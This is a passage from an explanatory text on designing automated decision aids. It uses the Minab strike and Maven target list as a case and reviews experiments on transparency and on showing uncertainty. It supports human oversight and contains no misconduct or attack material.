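According to Bloomberg's sources in The New Indian Express, the target also passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. The team at US Central Command that assesses risks to civilians had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the site. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

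The software's share of the blame is disputed. According to the Arms Control Association, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps did not show the site's conversion to a school, and that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was probably not the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Bloomberg found that some military personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies that this was its responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

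These positions are partly compatible. The mistaken classification was years older than the target list, so staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same error. (In the Chinese ship case, by contrast, the chatbot apparently introduced the mistake.) But faster software let planners process far more targets in a few days than they could examine individually. The officials' accounts don't establish whether the school would have been on the list without Maven, so nobody can divide the blame precisely.

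A pilot who accepted the route between the storms knew that forecasts could be wrong but didn't apply that knowledge, whereas the people who approved the strike at Minab apparently knew nothing that contradicted the database. They needed the analyst's note or a recent photograph, since another reviewer with the same information would have added little protection.

### Showing when an output may not fit

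When a display shows the age of an input, the useful date is when somebody last observed what the input describes, which may be long before the last edit or review. A database that displayed only the latest review date would have made the Minab entry look more recent than the imagery it was based on.

How long an entry stays reliable depends on how fast the thing it describes changes. If a share *r* of the correct entries becomes wrong each year, the share still correct after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. If 2% of military sites changed their use each year, about 13% of entries would be wrong after seven years without a new observation, or 130 in a list of 1,000. At 0.5% a year, about 34 would be wrong. According to The Decoder, US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years old. A radar position goes out of date in seconds. Designers therefore need a separate age limit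 for each kind of input, and the limits can't be so strict that most entries carry a warning.

The date also has to be hard to miss. Some pilots in the flight-planning experiment used the forecast map to plan the first part of the flight, when they should have used current weather, and seemed not to realize which map they had open. One overlooked the best route as a result. Layton and colleagues concluded that a display must make its state highly salient rather than merely include that information.

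Software can also compare sources and point out conflicts. With measurements, it can divide the difference between two readings by the error to be expected in that difference:

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the readings and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their typical errors, which the formula assumes are independent. If two navigation receivers each have a typical error of 0.1 nautical miles, a difference of 0.5 nautical miles between them gives a score of about 3.5. A score that high should almost never occur while both receivers are working. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had two receivers but did not have this kind of comparison between them.

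Categories such as "school" and "naval facility" can't be placed on a common scale, so the software should show both labels with their dates and let a person choose. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to human reviewers. Such comparisons work only between connected sources, and agreement is little evidence that an entry is correct if one database copied it from the other.

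A marker for unfamiliar cases takes more calculation. The simplest version checks whether each input lies within the range the developers tested, which would catch the chemical plant running at 20%. It would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. For two inputs, a common measure of distance from the tested cases is:

*D*² = (*z*₁² + *z*₂² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Each *z* is an input's distance from its average in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose temperature and pressure in a vessel usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D*² is about 2.4, which is ordinary. If the temperature is 1.5 above and the pressure 1.5 below, *D*² is 45. For normally distributed data, a value above 13.8 occurs about once in a thousand cases. Neither reading alone would set off a simple range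 check, but together they suggest a leak, a faulty sensor or some other condition that the developers never tested.

Operators can deal with missing knowledge and mismatched goals more directly if they can edit the tool's assumptions. A controller who knows that the westbound flight is about to climb could replace "stays at 35,000 feet" with "climbs to 37,000" and get a new forecast. Pilots with the constraints version of the flight planner could similarly change the weather it allowed. The planner suggested the dangerous eastern route through Texas with no turbulence or precipitation allowed, but the western route when a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. Pilots who made that change would have seen that the first suggestion depended on a preference for a smooth flight.

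Three of the ten pilots with the constraints version still chose the eastern route. Pilots could set limits on turbulence and precipitation but could not require a margin around a storm in case the forecast was wrong. Edits can also go out of date, so the next operator should be able to see on the display who made each one and when.

### Can software detect its own limits?

If software could detect every case it handles badly, it would hardly need an operator to check it. A skeptic might conclude that warnings about fit are least likely to appear when people most need them, because the developers probably overlooked the same things when they built the warnings as when they built the tool.

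The Minab strike supports much of this objection. An outdated entry for a military facility looks the same as any other to a program that compares it with earlier cases, so a marker for unfamiliar cases would probably have stayed off. The high confidence that officials described did not indicate a problem either. The flight planner's poor suggestion came from ordinary weather data, and the asthma patients in the pneumonia project were a familiar group in the hospital records. In all of these cases, the problem was something the inputs did not represent.

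But some checks don't require software to estimate its own competence. A program with access to either the 2019 note or satellite images of a playground could have found a conflict with the target database. According to Bloomberg's account in The New Indian Express, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or disqualifying information. These functions address the reported failure more directly than a confidence score would, provided that they can access the sources that contradict the record.

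The value of such a check depends on how many wrong targets it catches and how many correct ones it flags. In an invented example, a check screens 1,000 proposed targets, ten of them misclassified, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. It would flag eight wrong targets and about 50 correct ones. Reviewing those 58 at half an hour each would take 29 hours, which is feasible for a small team and far better than giving all 1,000 a hurried look. The check would still miss two misclassified targets.

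Those two could become more dangerous if reviewers take the missing flag as clearance. The dispute over Maven suggests this risk is real, because some of its users expected it to catch outdated intelligence, while its maker says it was never meant to. A plain green tick would encourage the same misunderstanding. With a line such as "compared with two databases; newest image seven years old", the reviewer can see which checks the software ran and has a reason to ask for a newer image.

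## Transparency: showing the tool's plan, reasons and expected outcome

In human factors research, transparency means showing, during use, what a tool is doing, why, what outcome it predicts and what its limits are. For example, a reviewer who reads "compared with two databases; newest image seven years old" learns what the software has done while there is still time to act on it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) quotes the National Academies committee's definition, "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system".

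Endsley separates transparency from explanation mainly by time. Transparency concerns the present and the near future, and it belongs on the operator's existing display. Explanation mostly concerns what the tool has already produced. A transparent display might show "keeps the pair seven miles apart; delays westbound flight one minute" next to the suggested ten-degree turn. An explanation would cover why the software recommended a turn rather than a climb, and the controller might ask for it once traffic had thinned out. The two overlap, because a reason shown beside a recommendation also explains it. In the experiments below, reasons count as transparency because people saw them on the display before they decided.

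### The SAT model

Designers often start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is any software or robot that pursues goals with some independence. The model's three levels are patterned on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (SA).

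Suppose an agent manages the drones and patrol boats that guard a naval base, and it recommends a plan for inspecting an unknown vessel near the harbor. The levels in the table come from the model, but the wording is invented.

| SAT level | Question it answers | What the screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | What is the agent trying to do? | "Inspect vessel. Plan A: send drone 2, now on the runway with 80% fuel." |
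| 2: reasoning | Why this plan? | "Drone 2 preferred to patrol boat because speed has priority. Route avoids closed airspace to the east." |
| 3: projection | What should happen? | "Arrives in 9 minutes with 55% fuel. Fog may hide the vessel." |

An operator who sees only the first line can check that drone 2 is available. The second line shows that the tool prioritized speed, which is a mistake if the commander wants to approach the vessel unnoticed. In that case, the boat may be the better choice. The third line shows that the drone could arrive on time and still see nothing. Level 3 also includes the projection's uncertainty, which raises separate design problems.

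Each level of Endsley's model builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require this of the levels in theirs. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. They also warn against expecting transparency to raise trust, since people who see more of how an unreliable tool works should trust it less. They expect more information to add to the operator's work, unless the software does a calculation the operator would otherwise have to do.

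Level 3 of the SAT model can be confused with Level 3 SA. The first is the agent's projection, shown as text or a graphic, while the second is the operator's own projection. An operator can read "arrives in 9 minutes" without knowing what the vessel will do before then. An experiment on transparency can therefore measure whether operators understand the tool, understand the situation, or decide correctly, and a gain in one of these is weak evidence of a gain in the others.

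### Understanding the tool and understanding the situation

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programs based on the SAT model. It describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display. The simplest showed the robot's position, resources, goal and view of its surroundings. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added the robot's predictions, and the fourth added how uncertain its information was.

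The researchers then asked factual questions about the robot. Participants understood its reasoning better and were better at foreseeing its future state when the display included its predictions than when it stopped at the motive. The uncertainty information made no further difference, and workload did not change. Participants understood the tool better, but this was partly because they could read answers from the display. For example, a question about the robot's arrival is easier to answer when the display gives its expected arrival time. The results do not show that participants knew more about the threats around the squad.

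*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, compared a transparent display with an opaque one. The study tested 24 Army aviators who had flown about 2,590 hours on average. In a desktop simulator, they did four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and balance the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks. When the estimate rose too high, the software either took over a task (a forced handoff) or suggested that the aviator hand it over (a voluntary one). The transparent display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and it let aviators partly adjust how the software made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each task. Each aviator spent ten minutes in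 each of the four combinations of display and handoff type.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays led to better comprehension and projection, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Their averages support the conclusion about comprehension but not the one about projection. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension was higher with the opaque display, at 0.70 against 0.57 with forced handoffs and 0.85 against 0.82 with voluntary ones. Projection was much higher with the transparent display, at 0.72 against 0.21 with forced handoffs and 0.54 against 0.36 with voluntary ones. Unless the averages are misprinted, the study is no evidence that transparency harms projection.

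It is also unclear how much these scores reflect awareness of the simulated flight. One comprehension question was about the tool (which tasks the software had automated in the previous round), and one projection question was about the experiment's schedule (how many seconds remained until the next request to rate workload). An aviator could answer both correctly without noticing that a fuel tank was draining. Because the panel was about workload and the software's thresholds, the study provides little evidence about the kind of transparency in the harbor example, where the agent gives reasons for a recommendation about the outside world.

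In some systems, understanding the tool is almost the same as understanding the situation. Nuclear plants, for example, have many interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. An operator who sees which condition is keeping a pump from starting learns about both the automation and the plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two made the workings of interlocks, controllers, protection systems and other local automation visible, and the crews' performance appeared to improve. In the third, the automation carried out the steps of a procedure while the crews followed it on separate displays devoted to the agent, and the benefit did not reappear.

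Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle from plant components to agents. Their results can't show why the third study differed, because both the kind of automation and the location of the information were different. Crews may gain less from seeing what an agent is doing if they have to look away from the plant to see it, in which case the remedy would be to move the information. It is also possible that crews learned about the procedure software from the agent's displays but little about the plant, in which case the remedy would be to change the information.

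### Catching a wrong recommendation

Transparency has helped people most clearly in experiments where they knew something that the tool did not. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with the basic plan, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its projections and their uncertainty as well. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information that the participant had, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

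As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. They also relied on the agent most appropriately with the fullest display, which matters when the agent is wrong in 37.5% of missions. Performance probably improved because participants could identify the agent's mistakes without redoing the plan. For example, a participant who has read that the commander wants a quiet approach can see the mistake when the agent chooses the fastest vehicle.

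Mercado and colleagues could not tell whether projections or uncertainty had helped, because the fullest display added both at once. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two separated, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Participants again performed best with everything on the screen, and their workload again stayed level, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. College students took part in both experiments.

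More information can also undo most of the benefit. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy approached one, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Participants also received text messages from their command, some of which confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared. Over three missions, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. To reject a wrong suggestion, participants had to connect it with the relevant message.

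One group of 20 saw only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a detour. Another group also saw the reason, such as "dense fog ahead". A third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as "dense fog ahead, 1 hour". In this first experiment, no group saw details of the detour, but participants knew it was at least as safe as the original route. The percentages below are calculated from the average number of suggestions of each kind that participants accepted or rejected.

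| What RoboLeader's message contained | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a detour | 93% | 54% |
| Notice and reason | 91% | 19% |
| Notice, reason and age of the information | 94% | 44% |

Giving the reason cut the average number of wrong suggestions accepted from 3.25 out of six to 1.14, and participants still accepted nearly all the right ones. Adding the age raised the average back up to 2.65. Both differences are statistically significant, although individuals varied widely. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of them had seen only the notice.

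This result casts some doubt on the advice that a display should show how old its data are. Wright and colleagues think the age confused people because its meaning was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog could be recent enough to trust or old enough to ignore, and participants could not tell which from the message. They also had to compare the report with what command had told them. A message such as "fog reported 1 hour ago; no later report received" would have made that comparison explicit and reminded participants of command's later message. The experiment did not test that wording, so this fix is a guess.

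The three outcomes diverged in this experiment. Wright and colleagues asked participants about objects and people along the route, the reasons for their own choices, and what would happen to the convoy next. The group that saw the age scored significantly higher on the first kind of question than the group that saw only the reason, and scores on the third kind tended to rise with each addition to the message. Yet the group with the age accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group with the reason alone, so participants can evidently know more about their surroundings and still be worse at judging advice.

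Trust ratings were also misleading. The group that saw the reason was best at rejecting wrong suggestions, but it gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that saw the age gave it 62. Chen and colleagues' warning applies here, because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and users were right to be somewhat suspicious of it. A developer who chose whichever of the three messages produced the most trust would have picked one of the worse ones.

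In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the detour as well as the original route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Adding the age of its information again appeared to do harm, as participants performed worse and decided faster. In her dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that the reasons did not improve situation awareness or trust in this setting either. Participants who knew about both routes rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whatever its messages contained.

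Individual differences mattered more in the second experiment. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were prone to complacency did worse than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave only a notice. Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that the right amount of transparency depends on the person and on what they already know about the task. Designers can act more easily on the second factor, because they know what else is on the display but seldom know which operators are complacent. If people can already compare the two routes, a reason from the agent adds little.

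### Agreeing more with the tool, right or wrong

The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues was a first sign that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with software, even when it is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same tendency in a version of that task where participants again chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. The software recommended the wrong vehicle in 20% of missions. The low-transparency display showed how the software weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar graphs and the arithmetic behind them.

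In the first of two experiments, 73 students accepted 88% of the right recommendations with low transparency and 92% with high. They did not become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their overall leaning toward agreement did change, as measured by a statistic called *c*:

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of right recommendations a person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong ones they accept, and *z* is the same conversion as in the formula for *d*′. A *c* of zero means the person leans neither way, and a negative *c* means they lean toward agreeing. The average *c* was −0.30 with low transparency and −0.48 with high transparency.

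To see what that means in practice, take an operator whose figures equal these averages. The formula implies that this person would accept about 28% of wrong recommendations with low transparency and 33% with high. In 100 missions, 80 with right recommendations and 20 with wrong ones, high transparency would lead to about three more good recommendations accepted and about one more bad one. That is a good bargain if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If following a bad recommendation costs more than about three and a half times as much as rejecting a good one, it is a poor bargain. (In the experiment itself, the rates at which people rejected wrong recommendations did not differ significantly, so the example shows what is at stake and should not be read as a measured loss.)

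Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe a recurring pattern in which transparency can make people's use of advice more accurate but also bias them toward agreeing with it. One possible reason for the bias is that a detailed display looks like evidence that somebody has checked the advice. Another is that seeing the software's working makes people faster at confirming correct advice, which they will get in most missions, but no more careful when the advice is wrong.

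But RoboLeader's reasons sharply reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, so transparency does not always encourage agreement. To spot a mistake with RoboLeader, participants only had to compare one short reason with one message from command. In the vehicle task, they had to compare several numbers on a graph with several symbols on a map. They could also see the whole map even with low transparency, much as participants in the second RoboLeader experiment had details of both routes. A reason may therefore help most when it gives the operator something simple to check that was not already on the display, but no single experiment has tested this directly.

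### Letting the operator ask for more

If people skim a detailed display because it is always there, they might read it more carefully when they have asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea by letting participants choose the level of transparency for each mission in one block of 50. In the first experiment, participants studied the mission for six seconds without seeing the recommendation, rated its difficulty, and then chose a display. They chose high transparency for 39% of missions, and more often for those that looked difficult to them.

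Mission risk did not significantly affect which transparency level participants chose, even though the researchers had told them that errors on high-risk missions would reduce their bonus more. Twelve of the 73 participants never chose high transparency and four always did. Participants were no more accurate when they could choose than when the display was fixed at low or high transparency. They also reported a higher workload in the block where they could choose, even though it had half as many missions as the block with fixed displays.

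A weakness of this experiment is that people had to choose before seeing the advice. A controller would more naturally ask for reasons after noticing that a suggestion looked odd. The second experiment, with 88 other students, removed the preview and let participants open the detailed display at any point with one click. Participants opened it in 43% of missions, and a quarter of them never opened it. Having the choice again produced no improvement over fixed displays.

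An optional display can save time compared with making people read everything. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants either requested information when they wanted it or had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could request it did so on 68% of trials, decided faster and reported more trust, with similar accuracy. But people ask for details when a case seems hard, so an optional display may not protect them from a wrong recommendation in a case that seems easy. Several airline pilots, for example, accepted the eastern route through Texas without examining it closely.

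### Does transparency add to the workload?

Evidence is mixed on the plausible objection that operators have no time for extra information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but took longer and reported a higher workload. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in either time or workload. In the first RoboLeader experiment, workload did not differ significantly between the three groups, whether measured by self-report or by eye measurements such as pupil size.

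Vogl and colleagues' study of Army aviators doesn't establish that the transparent panel overloaded them, though it seems at first to be the best evidence for the objection. The study combined ten measures and concluded that the panel raised workload and made multitasking less efficient. The combined analysis does show that the two displays affected the aviators differently, but the individual measures are less clear about whether the panel made things worse. Self-rated workload after each session averaged between 59.9 and 62.2 out of 100 in all four test conditions, and the lowest average was for a condition with the panel. Average multitasking efficiency was also better with the panel, at 0.76 and 0.83, than without it, at 0.62 and 0.64.

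Added information probably takes extra effort unless it saves the operator a step. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, bars slowed participants down only when they were shown without the arithmetic. Tatasciore and colleagues found that high transparency reduced decision times overall but did not make decisions more accurate. By contrast, pilots don't have to work out their own workload in order to fly, so a readout of it doesn't save them a step.

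Tatasciore and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, time pressure or competing tasks made people worse at using advice, and transparency did not offset this. That is a serious limit for a controller who is handling a dozen other flights. It also weakens Vogl and colleagues' proposal to provide transparency selectively or on demand, at least when the purpose is to catch errors, because busy operators are the least likely to ask for it.

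### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers who have pooled the evidence disagree about whether transparency works. A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments found an overall trend in its favor. The experiments covered people who responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them. In the first two roles, transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance without adding workload. But results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display, which fits what happened in the nuclear simulator.

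Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, considered narrative reviews of this kind inadequate and estimated the average effect statistically. One of her analyses combined ten studies that measured task performance. She could not conclude from it that transparency improves performance on average across comparable studies, but the analysis also did not show that transparency has no effect.

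Both results can be correct. As an invented example, suppose the true benefit of transparency averages 0.3 standard deviations but differs greatly between tasks, with a spread of 0.6, and each study measures its own benefit with a typical error of 0.3. For ten studies, the standard error of the average is

√((0.6² + 0.3²) / 10) ≈ 0.21

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. It includes zero, so a careful analyst can't conclude that there is a benefit on average. Yet about seven of the ten studies should have results in the favorable direction, and a reviewer who looks at the pattern will report a positive trend.

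In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) set out to quantify these benefits for use in models of human performance. Such models need a best estimate even when it is uncertain, so this purpose calls for a different standard than Rajabiyazdi's question of whether there is an average benefit at all. Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled their team's experiments with the vehicle task. High transparency had not improved accuracy in the latest two experiments, but the combined data showed better accuracy, faster decisions, lower workload and more trust. Pooling experiments that share a task reduces noise, but it can't show whether the result applies to other tasks.

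If the effect varies this much, a more precise average would be of limited use to a designer. In these studies, "transparency" covered the reason for a detour, the age of a fog report, a graph of fuel use and a pilot's estimated workload. In the first RoboLeader experiment, showing the reason helped people reject wrong advice, but adding a few words about the age of a report undid most of that benefit. An average across such different displays is little help in deciding whether the controller should see "keeps the pair seven miles apart" beside a suggested turn. Someone would have to test that line with controllers and include some wrong suggestions.

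## Showing how uncertain a forecast is

The software can't predict exactly how the wind will affect each aircraft, so a line such as "keeps the pair seven miles apart" sounds more certain than it is. The real distance might be six miles or eight. The SAT model includes such uncertainty in an agent's projections, but a designer still has to decide how to show it. The controller mainly needs to know how likely the aircraft are to come within five miles of each other, and whether that is likely enough to justify a turn.

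### Calibration and information

A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, developers group past forecasts with similar probabilities and count how often the event happened in each group. They need many cases because these counts vary by chance. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives an event a 20% chance on 50 occasions, the event could easily happen anywhere from 5 to 15 times.

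A calibrated forecast may not help people decide what to do. Suppose the roads in a town freeze on 20 of 100 winter nights. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of freezing every night. Another gives an 80% chance on 20 nights, and the roads freeze on 16 of them. On the other 80 nights, the second forecaster gives a 5% chance, and the roads freeze on four. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second helps the town decide which nights to salt the roads.

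The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.07, and the whole difference comes from the second forecaster's better separation of cold nights from mild ones.

### When a low probability justifies action

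Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. An operator who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. One who waits loses *L* in a share *p* of such cases, or *pL* on average. The precaution is cheaper on average when *C* < *pL*, which means

*p* > *C*/*L*

In an invented example, a plant operator can reduce output for an hour to protect a pump. The reduction costs $20,000, and a pump failure would cost $200,000, so the threshold for reducing output is a 10% chance of failure. If the forecast gives a 15% chance, waiting costs $30,000 on average and the operator should reduce output. In the evening, when electricity sells for more, the same reduction costs $40,000. The threshold rises to 20%, so with the same forecast the operator should wait.

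A tool that displays only "reduce output" has made this comparison using a cost that the operator can't see. If its developers entered the daytime cost, the advice will be wrong in the evening even if the forecast is perfect. If the tool shows the 15% instead, the operator, who knows what the reduction costs tonight, can make the comparison.

The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If reducing output saves the pump only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.20 and the operator should wait even during the day. The rule also minimizes average cost, so it suits decisions that people make hundreds of times. It is less suitable when a single failure would be ruinous or kill someone.

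### Probability, confidence and disagreement

The label "95% confident" beside "reduce output" could mean either that the pump will almost certainly fail or that reducing output is almost certainly the right choice. If the software estimates the chance of failure at between 12% and 18%, the whole range is above the daytime threshold of 10%, so confidence in the advice can be very high even though the pump will probably survive. An operator who reads 95% as the chance of failure will greatly overestimate the risk, and will probably trust the tool less when nothing breaks.

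Disagreement among model runs is a third quantity. Weather centers run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an ensemble. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues point out in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* that ensembles let forecasters estimate the likely error of each forecast. The runs spread further apart on an unsettled night than on a settled one.

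The share of simulation runs that predict an event is only a first estimate of its probability. If ten of 50 runs predict freezing, but the roads froze on 30% of past nights when ten runs predicted it, the display should show 30% rather than 20%. Runs can also agree because they share a mistake. Fifty runs that all use the reading from one faulty sensor may give nearly the same wrong answer.

### The road-salting experiments

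Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied whether ordinary people can use a probability to decide whether to take a precaution. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes in detail what appear to be the same three experiments. The experiments adapt a game that Roulston and colleagues designed.

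In the first experiment, 304 students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 simulated nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt, or save the money and pay a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The threshold for salting was therefore a one-in-six chance of freezing, or about 17%. Participants earned a small amount of real money if they managed their budget well.

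Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth group got a recommendation from a decision aid that applied the 17% threshold correctly.

On half of the nights, the researchers doubled the spread of possible temperatures around the forecast, which raised the average error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F. A wider spread can change the right decision, but a single forecast temperature doesn't show the spread. Suppose the forecast is 35°F and errors follow a normal curve. With a standard deviation of 3°F, the chance of 32°F or below is about 16%, just under the threshold for salting. With a standard deviation of 6°F, the chance is about 31%, so the manager should salt.

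LeClerc scored each decision by its long-run average cost, so luck did not affect the scores. The table shows how much more each group spent per night than it would have with the best possible strategy. It covers the 150 participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| Forecast shown | Excess cost, accurate forecasts | Excess cost, less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
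| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 |

Participants with either kind of probability did significantly better than those with only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants with probabilities salted more often on a matched set of nights (72%, up from 64%), which was right because freezing had become more likely. Those without probabilities salted less often (58%, down from 63%), probably because they had lost trust in the forecasts.

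But among the 134 participants who started with the less accurate forecasts, costs did not differ significantly between the four displays, even after the forecasts improved. Operators who spend their first weeks with a poor tool may therefore not benefit from seeing probabilities.

With the accurate forecasts, the best possible strategy cost $924 a night on average, salting every night cost $1,000, and participants who saw percentages spent about $1,015. A manager who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have done slightly better than the average participant in any of the groups. In the less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so salting every night was the best strategy. Those forecasts were calibrated, but they did not help with this decision because none of them could change what the manager should do.

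Participants' main mistake was waiting for too high a probability of freezing before salting. Those who saw percentages and reported a cutoff gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the correct threshold. Only two of the 155 who saw probabilities described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Showing the probability improved decisions overall but made them worse when freezing was unlikely and salting was still just worthwhile. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, participants who saw percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

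The recommendation would have produced perfect decisions if participants had followed it, but they mostly didn't, and their costs were not significantly lower than those of people with no advice. In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the threshold to one group and the long-run benefits to another. Neither explanation significantly lowered average costs or increased trust, although participants with recommendations made fewer mistakes on nights close to the threshold.

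One reason to distrust such advice is that it often looks wrong the next morning. With a threshold of one in six, even a perfect aid will recommend salt when the chance of freezing is only one in six. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a related experiment, in which participants were less likely to follow the advice when 38 of 56 salting recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the aid will miss more freezes. Showing the probability at least lets people know in advance that most of the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

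In the third experiment, some participants received both the probability and the recommendation. They spent $1,034 a night when the probability was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, while participants who saw only the temperature spent $1,121. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the advantages of both, but no group saw probabilities alone, so the experiment can't show that the recommendation added anything. Participants who received percentages and the recommendation still failed to salt on 60% of the nights just above the threshold. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) had reported that the combination was no better than probabilities alone.

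### Showing how far to trust the advice

A tool can display how likely its own advice is to be right, instead of the probability of an event. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed.

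The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also judged the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Being able to reverse a response matters because pilots who can recover from wrong advice depend less on the aid being right.

Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit in their 2024 experiment with the uncrewed-vehicle task. The 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with a basic display and half with one that showed the software's calculations. The software recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was also labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told these students that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were exactly calibrated, since in each block of 100 missions, 45 of the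 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were right.

Among students without confidence labels, seeing the calculations raised the share of right recommendations they accepted from 85% to 91%, and raised *d*′ from 1.79 to 2.18. They rejected wrong recommendations about as often as before. The labels made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Average *d*′ was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without them.

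Students who saw the labels were more willing to agree with the software when it was highly confident, whether it was right or wrong. In Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), they accepted 91% of right recommendations at high confidence and 87% when the software was somewhat confident. They also accepted 36% of wrong recommendations at high confidence, compared with 26% at the lower level. The gains on missions where the recommendation was right roughly canceled the losses on missions where it was wrong.

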